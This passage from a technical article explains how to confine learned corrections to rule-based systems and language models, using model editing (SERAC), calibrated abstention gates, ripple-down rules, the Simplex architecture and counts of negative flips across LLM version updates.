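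Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict negative flips, which are questions that a new version of a language model gets wrong after the old version got them right. On a multiple-choice test, they ranked questions by how low the new version's confidence was. Among questions the old version had answered correctly, this ranked a negative flip above another question 82% to 85% of the time. Across all questions, it did so only 59% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. A working gate has to handle all questions, because nobody has yet marked the old answers. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, where going back to the old answer doesn't help.

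### A scope classifier for edits

Model editing aims to change a few of a model's answers while leaving the rest alone. SERAC, the editor introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), never changes the original model. It stores each edit as text, such as a question about the British prime minister with the answer "Boris Johnson". For each new input, a *scope classifier* estimates the probability that each stored edit applies. If the most likely edit has a probability of at least one half, a second model uses it to answer. Otherwise, the original model answers.

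The scope classifier trains on inputs that an edit should affect and inputs that it shouldn't. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" belongs to the first group, although its answer differs from the edit's stored answer. The most useful examples in the second group are irrelevant inputs that look relevant to the edit.

Mitchell and colleagues measured *edit success*, the share of answers within an edit's scope that were right, and *drawdown*, the share of outputs outside the scope that changed. Drawdown also counts wrong answers that become right, so it isn't quite a negative-flip rate. The table gives both measures after ten simultaneous edits. MEND is an earlier editor that changes the model's weights.

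| Edit success / drawdown (%) | Simple questions | Harder questions | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 98.6 / 0.9 | 91.3 / 2.8 | 87.7 / 5.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.2 / 5.4 | 32.1 / 10.9 | 60.1 / 0.2 |
| MEND | 82.3 / 18.7 | 47.8 / 25.5 | 59.8 / 2.1 |

The gate was the weak point in fact-checking. It stayed shut for 99.3% of unrelated claims but only 70.6% of closely related claims that the edit should not have affected. Some of these related claims differ from an edit only by a number, such as 105,000 deaths instead of 111,000. On the harder questions, the second model was right about only 4% to 12% of inputs outside an edit's scope, so nearly every misfire would produce a wrong answer. If 90% of misfires produced wrong answers in the example of 100,000 cases, the break-even misfire rate would fall from 5% to 2.8%.

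The extra parts add little time or memory when the original model is large. For simple questions, processing an input outside the scope took 92 milliseconds instead of 87, and memory use rose from 2.96 to 3.47 gigabytes. For fact-checking, which used a smaller original model and a slower, more accurate gate, the time rose from 7 to 19 milliseconds.

### Setting the threshold by counting lost answers

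SERAC's threshold of one half is a convention, and a gate's default threshold can be badly wrong for a system whose right answers are valuable. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, set the threshold by the number of right answers lost. Zhang started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, already trained to answer multiple-choice questions about images. The model often guessed when a question had no valid answer, so Zhang froze it and added a gate that could only replace the chosen answer with "none of the above".

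The gate scores how answerable each question looks. Zhang used a separate set of labeled questions to choose the threshold that caught the most doubtful questions without losing more than a fixed share of right answers. The test had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions.

| Method | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
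| Original model | 54.6% | – | – |
| Gate, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Same gate, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Retraining with an added image-text signal | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Retraining on examples of abstention | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

The last two columns cover only answerable questions, where the gate can't correct a wrong answer. Three of these rows used the same gate, so the threshold alone caused the difference between 0 and 298 lost answers. The stricter settings gave up many useful interventions, and an owner who cares more about unanswerable questions might reasonably prefer retraining.

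Zhang also gives a guarantee for the strictest setting. If a new group of related questions comes from the same source as the K calibration groups, the chance of losing any right answer in it is at most 1 / (K + 1). With 183 calibration groups, that upper limit is about 0.5%. The guarantee no longer holds if the kinds of question change.

### Exceptions that apply under only one rule

Ripple-down rules confine a correction by attaching it to the rule it corrects. A program checks the exception only after that rule has applied. If the forum's "tren" rule has an exception for "entrenched", the exception can't affect a post that doesn't contain "tren".

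Brameld and colleagues describe how the system also stores the case that prompted each rule, called its *cornerstone case*. When an expert adds an exception, the system can show the cornerstone case of the rule above, and the expert picks a feature that distinguishes the new case from it. The old case then keeps its conclusion. Other cases under the same rule are not protected in this way, so a post that advertises the drug and also contains "entrenched" would now stay up.

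This method has worked at a large scale. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a hospital in Sydney used about 2,000 such rules in the early 1990s to write comments on laboratory results. A company that grew out of the project has customers with up to 16,000 rules, and a pathologist typically adds one in a minute or two. These figures show that people can maintain large sets of exceptions, but they don't count the correct conclusions that each new exception spoiled. In an IBM project on Indian street addresses, ripple-down rules and learned methods did about equally well in the area that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from the whole country.

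An owner can attach a learned component in the same way, by training it on all of one rule's decisions, right and wrong, and using it only when that rule applies. If the rule removes 100 comments a month, the component can change at most those 100 decisions. The drawback is that each rule that needs a component must have a separate one, trained on its own labeled data.

A related approach learns where each rule should not apply. *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "highly recommend". The rule is wrong when a customer writes that they would "highly recommend" a phone but for the poor service. The system trains a network to estimate whether a rule is valid for each case it matches, starting from examples that people have labeled. When the estimate is low, the rule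 is probably wrong, so it gives no label, and a classifier trained alongside the network can supply one.

In one test, people took 90 minutes to write 68 rules for sorting questions by type. The rules matched 95% of the unlabeled questions but were right only 64% of the time. A classifier trained on 68 labeled questions scored 72.9%. Adding the rules' majority answers as training labels lowered this to 71.5%, while Awasthi and colleagues' method raised it to 84.6%. However, their method combines the classifier with the rules on every case, so it does not confine the classifier to the gaps in the rules.

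### A trusted controller with the last word

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, limits what the learned component's actions can lead to, whereas the measures so far limit where it acts. A complex controller, which may be learned, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks the machine's state and hands control to a simple, well-tested controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could no longer keep it safe. Simplex can leave the simple controller running until the danger has passed, while a shield typically replaces single actions.

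Suppose a cart travels towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its trusted controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor checks twice a second, and between checks the learned controller could accelerate by 1 metre per second squared. By the next check, the cart could have travelled 5.1 metres and would then need another 27.6 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the trusted controller if the wall is less than 32.7 metres away.

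This guarantees only that the cart won't hit the wall, provided that the brakes and sensors work as assumed and the monitor's calculation is right. The learned controller could still drive worse than the trusted one everywhere beyond 33 metres. The margin also reduces performance, because the monitor has to allow for the worst the learned controller could do.

The same arrangement works for decisions if the owner can state the unacceptable outcome as a rule. For example, a forum could forbid its model from restoring any post that contains a home address. The final rule has to be narrower than the rules the model corrects, because a final check against the whole word list would block every post the model tried to restore.

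### Counting fixes and negative flips

A test plan starts by running the rules alone and the combined system on the same representative cases, then counting fixes and negative flips (right answers that become wrong) separately, because net accuracy can hide both. In Zhang's experiment, retraining with the image-text signal lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 percentage points, but this included 62 negative flips and 41 fixes.

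Reviewers need to label only the cases where the two outputs differ, since no other case can be a fix or a negative flip. If the 100,000 cases in the break-even example are yes/no decisions, the outputs differ on 3,350 of them. A random sample of 300 of those would contain about 85 negative flips, enough to estimate the total number of negative flips at roughly 780 to 1,120.

If n independent cases contain no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Zhang's gate lost no right answers in a second test of 912 answerable questions, but these came in 228 groups of related questions, so the true share of groups with a loss could be above 1%.

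Published rates for language models show how much an unconfined update can change. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, and then the percentage of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong.

| Accuracy change / negative flips (%) | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | GSM8K, school mathematics | MATH, competition mathematics |
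|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 / 29.3 | +3.1 / 2.6 | +7.5 / 5.2 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 / 29.1 | +4.8 / 8.1 | +23.6 / 20.0 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 / 28.3 | +12.7 / 23.6 | +1.8 / 55.2 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 / 27.4 | +9.2 / 4.2 | +19.6 / 6.1 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 / 24.7 | +35.6 / 4.9 | +32.0 / 17.7 |

Some of the flips on multiple-choice questions are probably lucky guesses that the new versions didn't repeat, because the old versions got only 28% to 42% of those questions right. The 365 flips between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro are 29.3% of the old version's right answers but 12.2% of all the questions. Zhang's 0.5% limit is also a percentage of the total, so it isn't directly comparable with percentages of right answers.

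Training for compatibility with the old version can reduce these losses. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports about 40% fewer negative flips for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but only 1% to 5% fewer where the new version was far better than the old.

Keeping the old version as a fallback seems to have limited benefit. In three selected tests, Sheng and Lu sent it the riskiest 10% of cases. In one programming test, this repaired 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it repaired 31% of the flips but produced no net gain, because it also lost answers that only the new version had right. Sheng and Lu chose the risk signals after seeing the results, so a gate used in practice would probably do worse.

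### Testing at the edge of the gap

A representative sample contains few cases that lie just outside the gap, so the plan needs a separate set of them. In SERAC's fact-checking test, the gate was over 99% accurate on random claims but failed on 29% of the near misses. The forum owner could take posts that quote abuse to object to it and rewrite them to endorse it, keeping the quotation marks and most of the words. If the model restores both versions of a post, it has learned the wrong feature.

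For factual edits, distance from the gap is easier to define. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) tests facts from one to five links away from an updated fact. If an update changes a company's chief executive, for example, the company's headquarters is one link away and the country of that headquarters is two. The test samples up to 30 facts at each distance, keeps only those the model answered correctly before the update, and counts how many it gets wrong afterward. A separate set of 50 unrelated questions shows whether the model has become worse overall.

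The next test is to run the learned component on all cases without the rules or the gate, which shows how much the system's safety depends on the gate. SERAC's second model would fail this test badly, which is acceptable only while the gate is accurate and stays in place. Removing the shield in Snake was a test of this kind.

The owner should repeat all these tests whenever a rule changes, even if the change is an obvious improvement, because a component that adapted to the old rule's mistakes can keep correcting for them after they are gone. The threshold also needs recalibrating, since a new rule changes which cases reach the gate. The comparison is quicker with a permanent test set that, like a set of cornerstone cases, collects every fix and negative flip reviewers have confirmed. The set should also include ordinary cases that the old rule handled correctly, since nobody had a reason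 to record them.
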